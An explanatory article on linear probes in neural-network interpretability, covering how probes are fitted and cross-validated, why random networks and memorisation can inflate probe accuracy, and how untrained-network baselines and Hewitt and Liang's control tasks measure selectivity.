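# Does linear probe accuracy show that a neural network represents a variable?

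## What is a linear probe, and what is it used to claim?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a logistic or ridge regression, that researchers train to predict some variable from the internal activity of a neural network. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the variable accurately on data it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network "represents" the variable. For example, they might conclude that a language model represents the sentiment of a film review, or that a game-playing program represents the position on the board. The method takes little compute and works on nearly any network, so it has become a standard tool of interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks. Whether the probe's accuracy justifies the conclusion depends largely on what "represents" means, and people use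 the word for at least three different things.

### Hidden activity

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through internal units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. The units' numbers at one moment, or at one word of a text, form a vector called the network's hidden activity (many papers call it activations). A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and its hidden activity at each step depends on the new input and the previous hidden activity. Anything the network carries over from earlier steps must be in that hidden activity.

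In a hypothetical example, a recurrent network with 256 hidden units plays a game with two levers. At each step it pulls one lever and receives a payoff, and its next input is the lever it pulled and the payoff it received. One lever has a higher average payoff. The game randomly picks which one at the start of each episode, or complete run of the game, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. A researcher records the network's hidden state at every step of 40 episodes of 50 steps, which gives 2,000 vectors of 256 numbers. No single input reveals the better lever, because the worse one sometimes gives a high payoff too. To play well, the network must carry forward some information about earlier payoffs, and the researcher wants to know whether that information is a representation of which lever is better.

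### The probing procedure

The researcher first freezes the network, so that nothing done to the probe can alter it, then runs it and saves the hidden vectors. Each vector needs a label, the value of the target variable at that moment. Here the label is 1 if the right lever pays more in that episode and 0 if the left one does, so all 50 vectors from an episode share a label. The probe is then a logistic regression from vector to label:

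p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the hidden vector, w is a list of 256 weights (one per unit), b is a single offset, and p is the probe's probability for "right". The probe predicts "right" whenever w · h + b is above zero. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in the 256-dimensional space, perpendicular to w. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with an added penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. For a target with several categories, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per category. For a continuous target, ridge regression predicts the value as w · h + b and minimises squared error plus the same penalty. All of these problems are convex, so they have no poor local minima.

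A probe with 257 adjustable numbers can pick up quirks of the vectors it trained on, so the researcher needs to measure its accuracy on held-out data. With only 40 episodes, permanently setting some aside for testing would waste data, so the researcher uses cross-validation instead. They divide the episodes into five groups, called folds, of eight whole episodes each. They train a probe on four folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat with a new probe until they have tested on every fold. Each round uses 1,600 vectors for training and 400 for testing. Each of the 2,000 vectors then has a prediction from a probe that never trained on it, and the decoding accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. Suppose it is 80 per cent.

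That figure should be compared with chance, the accuracy obtainable without looking at the hidden activity. If the game favours each lever equally often, chance is about 50 per cent. But forty draws rarely split evenly. If the right lever was better in 23 of the 40 episodes, someone who always answers "right" scores 57.5 per cent, and the 80 per cent should be compared with that score.

For continuous targets, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe can score below that on held-out data. *SkyNet* (2026), a study of an agent that plays a game with hidden cards, fitted ridge probes with five-fold cross-validation on 44,179 decision steps from 150 games. For one hidden quantity, the true score advantage, R² was −1.062 in the baseline agent and −0.334 in an agent with extra training to track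 hidden information. The paper interprets the increase as a sign of better alignment with the hidden state. That may be right, but both probes did worse than guessing the average, so their scores are weak evidence that either network represents the quantity linearly.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher labels the variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher labelled the variable in the wrong form.

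### Where the method comes from

The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network to find out whether information about some factor was present there. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. Like thermometers, the probes took readings without changing what they measured, because no training signal passed from them back into the network.

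Language researchers had been training similar classifiers since about 2015. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained recurrent networks to work out spelled-out sums such as "(ten minus (five plus three))", one word at a time. They wanted to know whether the best network solved each inner bracket separately and stored the result for later, or kept a running total. The two strategies require different intermediate numbers at each word, so the researchers trained linear "diagnostic classifiers", their name for probes, to predict each set of numbers from the hidden activity. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. They concluded that the network roughly follows the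 running-total strategy. If a diagnostic classifier is highly accurate, they wrote, "this indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network".

The experiment is better than that sentence suggests, because a comparison between two rival hypotheses on the same hidden activity is harder to explain away than one high score. Hupkes and colleagues also kept the classifier linear so that it would only read out what is there, since a more powerful one might do the computing itself. Comparing a probe to a thermometer ignores that possibility. John Hewitt's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) proposes thinking of probes as craftspeople instead, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material.

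### Linear probes today

Probing has spread along with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden activations. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Probes can be used to monitor chatbots for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes on the activity of Google's Gemini models as a promising alternative to a separate model that reads everything a chatbot receives and writes, which adds delay and expense. In robotics, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A linear probe predicted how much of the current task remained, with an R² of 0.95, and they used it to build an alarm for stalled robots. Probes are also used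 for scientific questions. In a setting closer to the lever game, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, forms plans. The researchers probed for the squares the agent would step on later and the directions in which it would push the boxes.

### Three things "the network represents X" can mean

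In its weakest sense, "the network represents X" means that X is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the hidden units predicts X on new data. For the lever agent, a single flat boundary would have most vectors from right-is-better episodes on one side and most vectors from left-is-better episodes on the other, including vectors from episodes not used to train the probe. Above-chance accuracy on held-out data is direct evidence for this claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists showing that information is present as an appropriate use of probing.

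People often also mean that the network has made X easier to decode than it was in the input. The lever agent's inputs over a whole episode contain good evidence about which lever is better, but that evidence has to be computed from them. A high payoff is evidence for whichever lever the agent just pulled, and no weighted sum of raw pulls and payoffs can take account of that. If the network has done this tallying, its hidden activity may hold the result in a form that a linear probe can decode. Probe accuracy on hidden activity is not enough to show that the network has made X easier to decode. It has to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on the raw input, on a network with random weights, or on a control task whose labels a probe can only memorise. The Sokoban study made the first of these comparisons, training baseline probes on what the agent sees to separate what the agent had computed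 from what the probes could learn to compute themselves.

Alain and Bengio recognized early on that information can be decodable before a network makes it easier to decode. A layer can only preserve or lose information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they tested. The pixels already contained the information about what was in the picture, and the layers changed it into a form that a linear probe could decode more accurately.

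Finally, the claim may be that the network uses X. For the agent, this would mean that it chooses its levers partly because of the activity from which the probe decodes the better one. Most readers will take "represents" to mean this, but probe accuracy doesn't directly test it, because the probe doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Testing it requires an intervention, such as shifting the hidden activity until the probe's output flips from "right" to "left" and checking whether the agent changes levers. In the robot study, Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe had an R² of 0.95, but shifting the activity along the probe's direction did not move the robot's actions towards those of a later stage of the task. They tried only one direction at one early layer, so the model may still track progress in some other way.

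The evidence a researcher needs depends on the probe's purpose. A monitor only has to predict the variable, so decodability is enough if it holds on new data, which it may not. When *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A claim about how the agent makes its choices also needs evidence that the agent uses the variable.

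### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophers' accounts of representation to propose three criteria for testing whether a neural network's hidden activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

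Information is the one that a probe can test. Harding measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden activity h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Any probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is at least H(Z | h), so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information h carries about Z. If two levers are equally likely to be the better one, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the lever probe's expected loss is 0.7 bits, the hidden activity carries at least 0.3 bits about which lever is better. However, the criterion does not depend on how the information is encoded. The agent's full history of pulls and payoffs carries at least as much information about the levers as its hidden activity does, so meeting the criterion does not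 show that the network has made that information easier to decode.

Harding's criterion for use is that an intervention that removes the information about Z, while leaving other information unchanged, makes the system do its task worse. Yetman (2025) gives a similar account in *Representation in large language models*, with four conditions: a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in the behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets even for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk, but does not function as a map for that person. Unlike Harding, Yetman does not require that misrepresentation be possible. On both accounts, probe accuracy settles only whether the state carries the information.

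A network can misrepresent a variable, and this affects how to interpret a probe's errors. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object that is really on the right. The person's internal states depend on what is in view as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of statistical dependence cannot show that they are wrong. Suppose that in one episode the left lever is better, but the right one pays out by luck on the first few pulls. The probe outputs "right", which is scored as an error. The probe may have decoded the hidden activity incorrectly. Or it may have decoded it correctly and the agent has been misled, in which case a real representation of the better lever should produce this error. Accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. Harding's test is to correct the hidden activity so that it indicates the left lever,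 change as little else as possible, and see whether the agent then plays better.

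## Why can a probe succeed when the network has learned nothing?

There are two reasons a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing about the target variable. First, a linear probe with hundreds of weights can fit almost any set of labels if it has few enough training examples, even labels unrelated to the hidden activity. Second, a network with random weights transforms its input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can often recover facts that the network never learned to compute.

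### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can fit perfectly. Take p points in N dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which allows 2^p labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat surface through the origin has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. If the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labellings is

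C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Start with a separable labelling of p points and add a new point. If one of the surfaces that separate the old points passes through the new one, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new separable labellings. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing the surface through a given point costs one dimension of freedom, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings lead to two. This gives

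C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

A single point always has two separable labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there produces the formula.

The lever probe has 256 weights and an offset, which works like a weight on an extra unit that always equals 1, so N is 257. For any p up to 257, the bracket contains every term from (p−1 choose 0) to (p−1 choose p−1). These add up to 2^(p−1), so all 2^p labellings are separable. For 514 vectors, the bracket contains the first half of the terms, which by symmetry add up to half the total, so half of all labellings are separable. The separable fraction falls sharply around that point. By Orhan's approximation for large p, the probe could separate about 99.9 per cent of the labellings of 450 vectors but only about 0.02 per cent of the labellings of 600.

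So if the researcher recorded 250 vectors in general position and labelled them by tossing a coin, some setting of the probe would classify all 250 correctly. The training score is also unreliable when there are more vectors than the probe can separate. Each round of cross-validation in the lever example uses 1,600 training vectors. If their labels were coin tosses, a least-squares probe would still get about 67 per cent of them right, because 257 adjustable numbers can account for roughly 257/1,600 of the variance in any labels.

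All of this concerns the probe's training data. On new vectors with new coin tosses, the same probe would be right about half the time. Orhan's derivation also shows why a perfect fit can be worthless for prediction. With 256 or fewer training vectors, every labelling has a separating surface that passes through any new point in general position, so a probe that fits every training label could give the new point either label. Held-out accuracy guards against this false success, but only if the test data are independent of the training data. When steps from one episode fall on both sides of the split, the test set contains near-copies of training vectors with the same labels, and the probe can score well by memorizing the training data.

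Cover's count is an upper bound, because real hidden activity is rarely in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that points not in general position have fewer separable labellings, and that the number of dimensions the points span sets the upper limit. If all the lever agent's hidden vectors lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, the halfway mark would come at 42 vectors or fewer, not 514.

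Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated that the activity of a language model working through logic puzzles had only about ten dimensions. But such estimates describe where most of the variation is, and a probe with no penalty on its weights can also exploit directions in which the activity barely varies. Chun and colleagues therefore measured separability without training a probe, by calculating how many random dimensions it takes, on average, to separate the activity for "true" from the activity for "false" at one step of a puzzle. The activity became much easier to separate just before the model wrote down the answer to that step, then harder to separate until the model needed the answer again. The accuracy of ordinary linear probes barely reflected these changes, because it stayed high long after the computation.

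### What a random network keeps of its input

Most recurrent networks update their hidden activity by a rule like this one:

h_t = φ(W_in u_t + W h_(t−1) + b)

Here u_t is the input and h_t is the hidden activity at step t, W_in and W are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a fixed function, such as tanh, that squashes each unit's value. Even before training changes the random starting weights and offsets, h_t depends on earlier inputs.

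Engineers have used random networks with trained readouts for decades. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, introduced the echo state network, which leaves the recurrent weights at random values and trains only the weights to the output units. A researcher who fits a linear probe to an untrained recurrent network builds the same thing. Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025), in *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, list forecasting chaotic weather among the successes of echo state networks. The readout could not make such forecasts if the random part retained no information about recent inputs.

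The method relies on the echo state property, which means that the hidden activity eventually depends only on the inputs and not on the network's starting state. This property is guaranteed if the product β of the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector and the steepest slope of φ is below 1. The influence of an input from k steps ago then shrinks at least as fast as β^k, so the activity mostly reflects recent inputs.

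Linear memory capacity measures how much of the past a linear readout can recover. To measure it, researchers feed the network a stream of independent random numbers and, for each delay τ, train a readout to reproduce the number from τ steps ago. C(τ) is the squared correlation between the readout's output and the true number, so it is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. The capacity is the sum of C(τ) over all delays. Jaeger proved that it cannot exceed n, the number of units, and Singh and colleagues found that it is about 0.6n in practice for sparse random networks. Some published measurements may be too low, though. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, studied linear networks, whose exact capacity is known from theory, and traced the shortfalls in earlier measurements to numerical errors. Even so, a probe trained on limited data will have difficulty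 recovering inputs that have faded to almost nothing, even if exact arithmetic would allow it.

The pulls and payoffs in one lever-game episode total 100 numbers, well below the bound of 256 for 256 units, so the bound easily allows the network to remember the recent part of an episode. Identifying the better lever also requires matching payoffs to pulls, and a random network can do some of this too. Each unit adds the pull and the payoff and passes the sum through a curve, so its response to a payoff generally depends on which lever was pulled. A weighted sum of many such units can approximate "recent payoffs from the right lever minus recent payoffs from the left". Singh and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the curve converts some of the network's memory for raw inputs into memory for combinations of them, while the total still cannot exceed n.

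### Probes on untrained language networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured how well probes perform on a network with random weights. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on several language tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, and left one LSTM untrained. They then trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden activity at that word, using newspaper text with 45 possible tags. As a baseline, they ignored the network and gave each word its most common tag in the training set. They repeated everything with 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the probes' training sentences.

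| Classifier's training data | Most frequent tag for the word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one and achieved more than half of that network's improvement over tagging each word in isolation. With 1 per cent of the data, the gap grew to 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the method that uses no network. The pattern was the same on a harder task, with 1,327 tags that describe each word's grammatical role in more detail. With all the data, the untrained network scored 85.4 per cent and the best trained one scored 93.1. With 1 per cent of the data, they scored about 61 and 84.

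Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserved the identities of neighbouring words, and that a classifier with enough examples could memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from the hidden activity. These classifiers did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, which supports the explanation. It also makes the trained networks' advantage in tagging more convincing, since that advantage can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

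Chun and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that linear probes can score highly on random features. But Zhang and Bowman's classifier had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so it wasn't linear and could memorise combinations more easily.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) gives better evidence for linear classifiers. Wieting and Kiela took word vectors already trained on large amounts of text and combined the vectors in each sentence by random methods: a random projection of each word, a random LSTM or an echo state network. Each method produced 4,096 numbers per sentence, on which they trained a logistic regression for tasks such as classifying reviews by sentiment. Averaged over ten tasks, the best random method scored 1.7 points below InferSent, a trained sentence encoder, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, another trained encoder that had taken about a month to train.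 However, SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. Also, only the step that combined the words was random, so the random encoders still relied on a great deal of learning in the word vectors.

Random encoders did best on tasks that depended on which words were present. A classifier identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right 97.1 per cent of the time on random projections, compared with 93.5 per cent on InferSent and 79.9 per cent on SkipThought. Random projections ignore word order, so they scored 49.8 per cent, which is chance, on detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped. The echo state network, which does carry word order, scored 62.9 per cent on that task without any training, compared with 57.3 per cent for InferSent and 69.4 per cent for SkipThought.

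The number of dimensions also affected accuracy. In classifying questions by type, pooling the original 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.8 per cent when each vector was randomly projected into 4,096 dimensions before pooling. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size, since a larger vector gives the classifier more features to use.

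### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. In the paper's equivalent for language models, the researchers randomised all the weights in Google's BERT. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the hidden activity over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe's cross-validated accuracy was above chance.

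A likely reason a probe can succeed on BERT with random weights is that the network still gives every word its own vector. The average vector for a sentence containing "awful" therefore differs from the average for one containing "excellent", and a probe can learn the difference. The base version of BERT also has 768 units per layer, so by Cover's formula a probe could fit any labelling of 300 vectors in general position. Cross-validation rules out such overfitting as the explanation, provided the sentences are independent.

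The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many randomised copies. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each of B copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks seldom do as well. With B copies, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.01 for 100.

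In a sentiment test with 100 copies of BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. The test could not distinguish any layer from the randomised models, though the later layers showed a trend towards beating them. For parts of speech, on 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the randomised models, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing. Beating chance on sentiment, even by a wide margin, was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned anything about it, although a larger sample might have separated the trained model's scores from the randomised models' scores.

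In a third test, the researchers probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. This time they kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to words before any processing, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, with a Z-score of about 100 against guessing. Random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, with a Z-score of about 25 against the random layers by the end. The Z-score can be this large even when the difference in R² is small, because it measures the difference relative to the spread among the random copies, which may be tiny. So most of the geographic information the probe could decode was already in the word embeddings, and the later layers added a little.

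### What the untrained-network baseline can settle

For the lever agent, the researcher might create 20 copies of the network with random weights and feed them the pulls and payoffs recorded from the trained agent, so that every network receives the same inputs. Suppose the probes on the copies average 70 per cent accuracy and none reaches the trained network's 80. Then p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Always answering "right" scores 57.5 per cent. The probes on the random copies beat that by an average of 12.5 points, and training adds another 10. The random copies might do this well partly because a competent agent pulls the better lever more often, so its recent pulls already indicate which lever is better. The p-value accounts only for chance variation in the random weights. All the networks share the same 40 episodes, and a different 40 might have given a different gap between the trained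 network and the random copies.

The baseline measures how much more accurately a given probe, with a given amount of data, can decode the variable after the network is trained than before. A clear gap is evidence that training made the variable easier to decode. It does not show whether the network learned the variable itself or something correlated with it, or whether the network uses either.

The absence of a gap between trained and untrained networks is harder to interpret. A trained network might rely heavily on information that random weights would have preserved anyway. Zhang and Bowman's trained networks scored below the untrained ones on neighbouring words, but this doesn't show that they carried no information about those words. The size of the gap also depends on choices that have little to do with the trained network. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, it grew from 3 points to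 20 when they cut the classifier's training data. The scale of the random weights also matters, since a recurrent network with very small weights loses information about its inputs within a few steps and is easy to outperform. Researchers should therefore report how they set the random weights, and preferably compare the networks at several sizes of training set.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different kinds of randomisation test different things. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers above them tests whether those layers add to what the embeddings contain. Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. Probing partly trained copies can show when during training the variable became easier to decode.

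The paper also suggests applying a random rotation to the hidden activity, but this doesn't help with the lever probe. A linear probe with the penalty λ‖w‖² will score exactly the same as before, because rotating its weights to match doesn't change the penalty. Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network intact and tests only whether the score beats chance. None of these comparisons directly measures how much a probe gains by memorising labels for recurring inputs, such as common words. Control tasks are designed to measure this.

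## What are control tasks and selectivity?

A control task is a set of made-up labels for the same data, which a probe can predict only by memorising them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed the idea for language models. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a second probe to predict those labels from the same hidden activations. The network cannot have learned the random labels, so the second probe can only learn them from its own training examples. If it is nearly as accurate as the probe trained on the real labels, memorisation could also explain much of that probe's accuracy.

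### How a probe can memorise its way to a high score

A language model's hidden activity usually carries the identity of the current word along with whatever else the network has computed. Hewitt's essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* shows why this matters, using a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that doesn't distinguish R from S. If the network's hidden activity also identifies the current word, a probe can learn from its training labels which words are R and which are S. This raises the probe's accuracy, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network distinguishes the two.

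The same can happen with English. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. The probe will be wrong for "a long walk", where "walk" is a noun, but this approach works most of the time. Zhang and Bowman's baseline, which gives each word its most common tag, was right 89.9 per cent of the time.

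### Building a control task

Linguists distinguish word types from word tokens. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Hewitt and Liang draw a random label C(v) for each type v, and every token of that type then gets the same label wherever it occurs:

control label of token i = C(x_i), where x_i is the token's type

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of 45 labels, in proportion to how often each label occurs in the real data, so the control task has about the same mix of labels as the real one. If "dog" is assigned the preposition label, it has that label in every sentence, in both training and testing. The label for "dogs" is drawn independently, so no rule connects the two, and the probe has to learn each type's label separately.

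Their other task is to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the head of "the" is "dog" and the head of "dog" is "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position for each word type wouldn't work. Hewitt and Liang instead assign each type one of three rules at random, with equal probability: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

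Even a probe with a perfect memory can't know the random label of a word it has never seen. If s is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, and c is chance accuracy on the remaining tokens, the highest score to expect is

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

If s were 95 per cent and c were 10 per cent, for example, the ceiling would be 95.5 per cent. The probe would have to identify the word from its hidden vector every time and have memorised the label of every word in the training set to reach it.

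Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. They trained their probes on the first layer's activations for 39,832 sentences of newspaper text, and compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For finding heads, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a weight matrix.

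| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training.)

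On tagging, the linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and that of the probe with one hidden layer is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so it made the probe much better at memorising but hardly any better at tagging. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain in tagging may come from the probe's extra capacity. They don't show that it does, because a probe that can memorise 92.8 per cent of arbitrary labels may not have relied on memory for the real ones.

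Hewitt and Liang also examined the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten neural-network probes. The network probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often labelled singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that the network probes could detect "looks plural" and "is a proper name" separately and combine them, which the linear probes could do less easily. This reading of the errors was informal, but it illustrates how a more powerful probe can produce its own distinctions.

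Choosing a linear probe does not rule out memorising, since the linear probe also got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right. How much it memorises also depends on its settings. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by restricting the probes, often with little loss of accuracy.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the method to 25 newer language models, with one random label for each word form. Their linear probes were again more selective than small neural networks on average. For inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, linear accuracy in English was about 90 to 100 per cent at nearly every layer, and selectivity was 40 to 60 points. For the lexeme, or base word (such as "walk" for "walked"), accuracy was 80 to 100 per cent in the early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute most of that accuracy to surface correlations.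 But one would expect near-zero selectivity here, because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme. Both the real task and the control task therefore mostly require the probe to identify the word form and recall its label.

### Comparing layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity. They also tested an LSTM with random, untrained weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The linear probes scored as follows, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

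| Hidden activity | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input words, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use it to help guess the tag. If so, the first layer's lead in accuracy may have nothing to do with how well it represents parts of speech. Hewitt adds in his essay that the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question.

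The untrained network shows why Hewitt and Liang wanted a second measure. With one-hidden-layer probes, it scored 97.1 per cent on part-of-speech tagging and ELMo's second layer scored 97.0, so by accuracy alone the second layer appears to have learned nothing about parts of speech. But the second layer's selectivity was 8.8, against 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer, which have less access to word identity, must rely on something the network learned. "Must" is a little strong, since the linear probe could still memorise 65.2 per cent of the random labels from that layer. Still, the second layer's probes reached nearly the same accuracy with less help from word identity, which is reasonable evidence that the layer provides other useful information.

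The paper says that selectivity is consistently higher on the second layer across all the probes and both tasks, but its own figures don't quite support this. For finding heads, the bilinear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (89.7 against 84.5 per cent) and no less selective (6.7 against 6.2). The one-hidden-layer probe was more selective on the second layer than on the first (1.4 against −1.0).

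### Why shuffling the labels is a different test

Many researchers run a simpler check in which they shuffle the labels among individual examples and retrain the probe. People often call this a control task as well, but it can't measure memorising on held-out data. Suppose p(y) is the share of test examples whose shuffled label is y, and q(y) is the share for which the probe predicts y. If the test labels are unrelated to the hidden vectors and to the labels the probe trained on, then

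expected accuracy = Σ p(y) × q(y), summed over the possible labels

With two equally common labels, the probe's expected test accuracy is 50 per cent whatever it predicts. Memorising the training set does not help, because nothing the probe memorised applies to the test examples.

Shuffling the labels token by token in Hewitt and Liang's experiment would have made "the" a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so the linear probe and the 1,000-unit network would both have scored at chance on new sentences. Subtracting chance from their part-of-speech accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3% would have made them look almost equally selective, but with the real control task their selectivity differed by 21.5 points. A control task can detect memorising on held-out data only if its random labels are assigned to something that recurs in both training and testing, as words do.

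*Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the network's error on its training data kept falling, but its performance on new people went to chance. The network was memorising the shuffled scores, and this didn't show in its results on new people. The researchers take the contrast with the real scores as confirmation that the original result wasn't due to memorising or spurious correlations. Testing on unseen people is already good evidence against memorising, and the shuffle adds little to it. The shuffle also can't rule out spurious correlations, because it breaks them along with the genuine ones.

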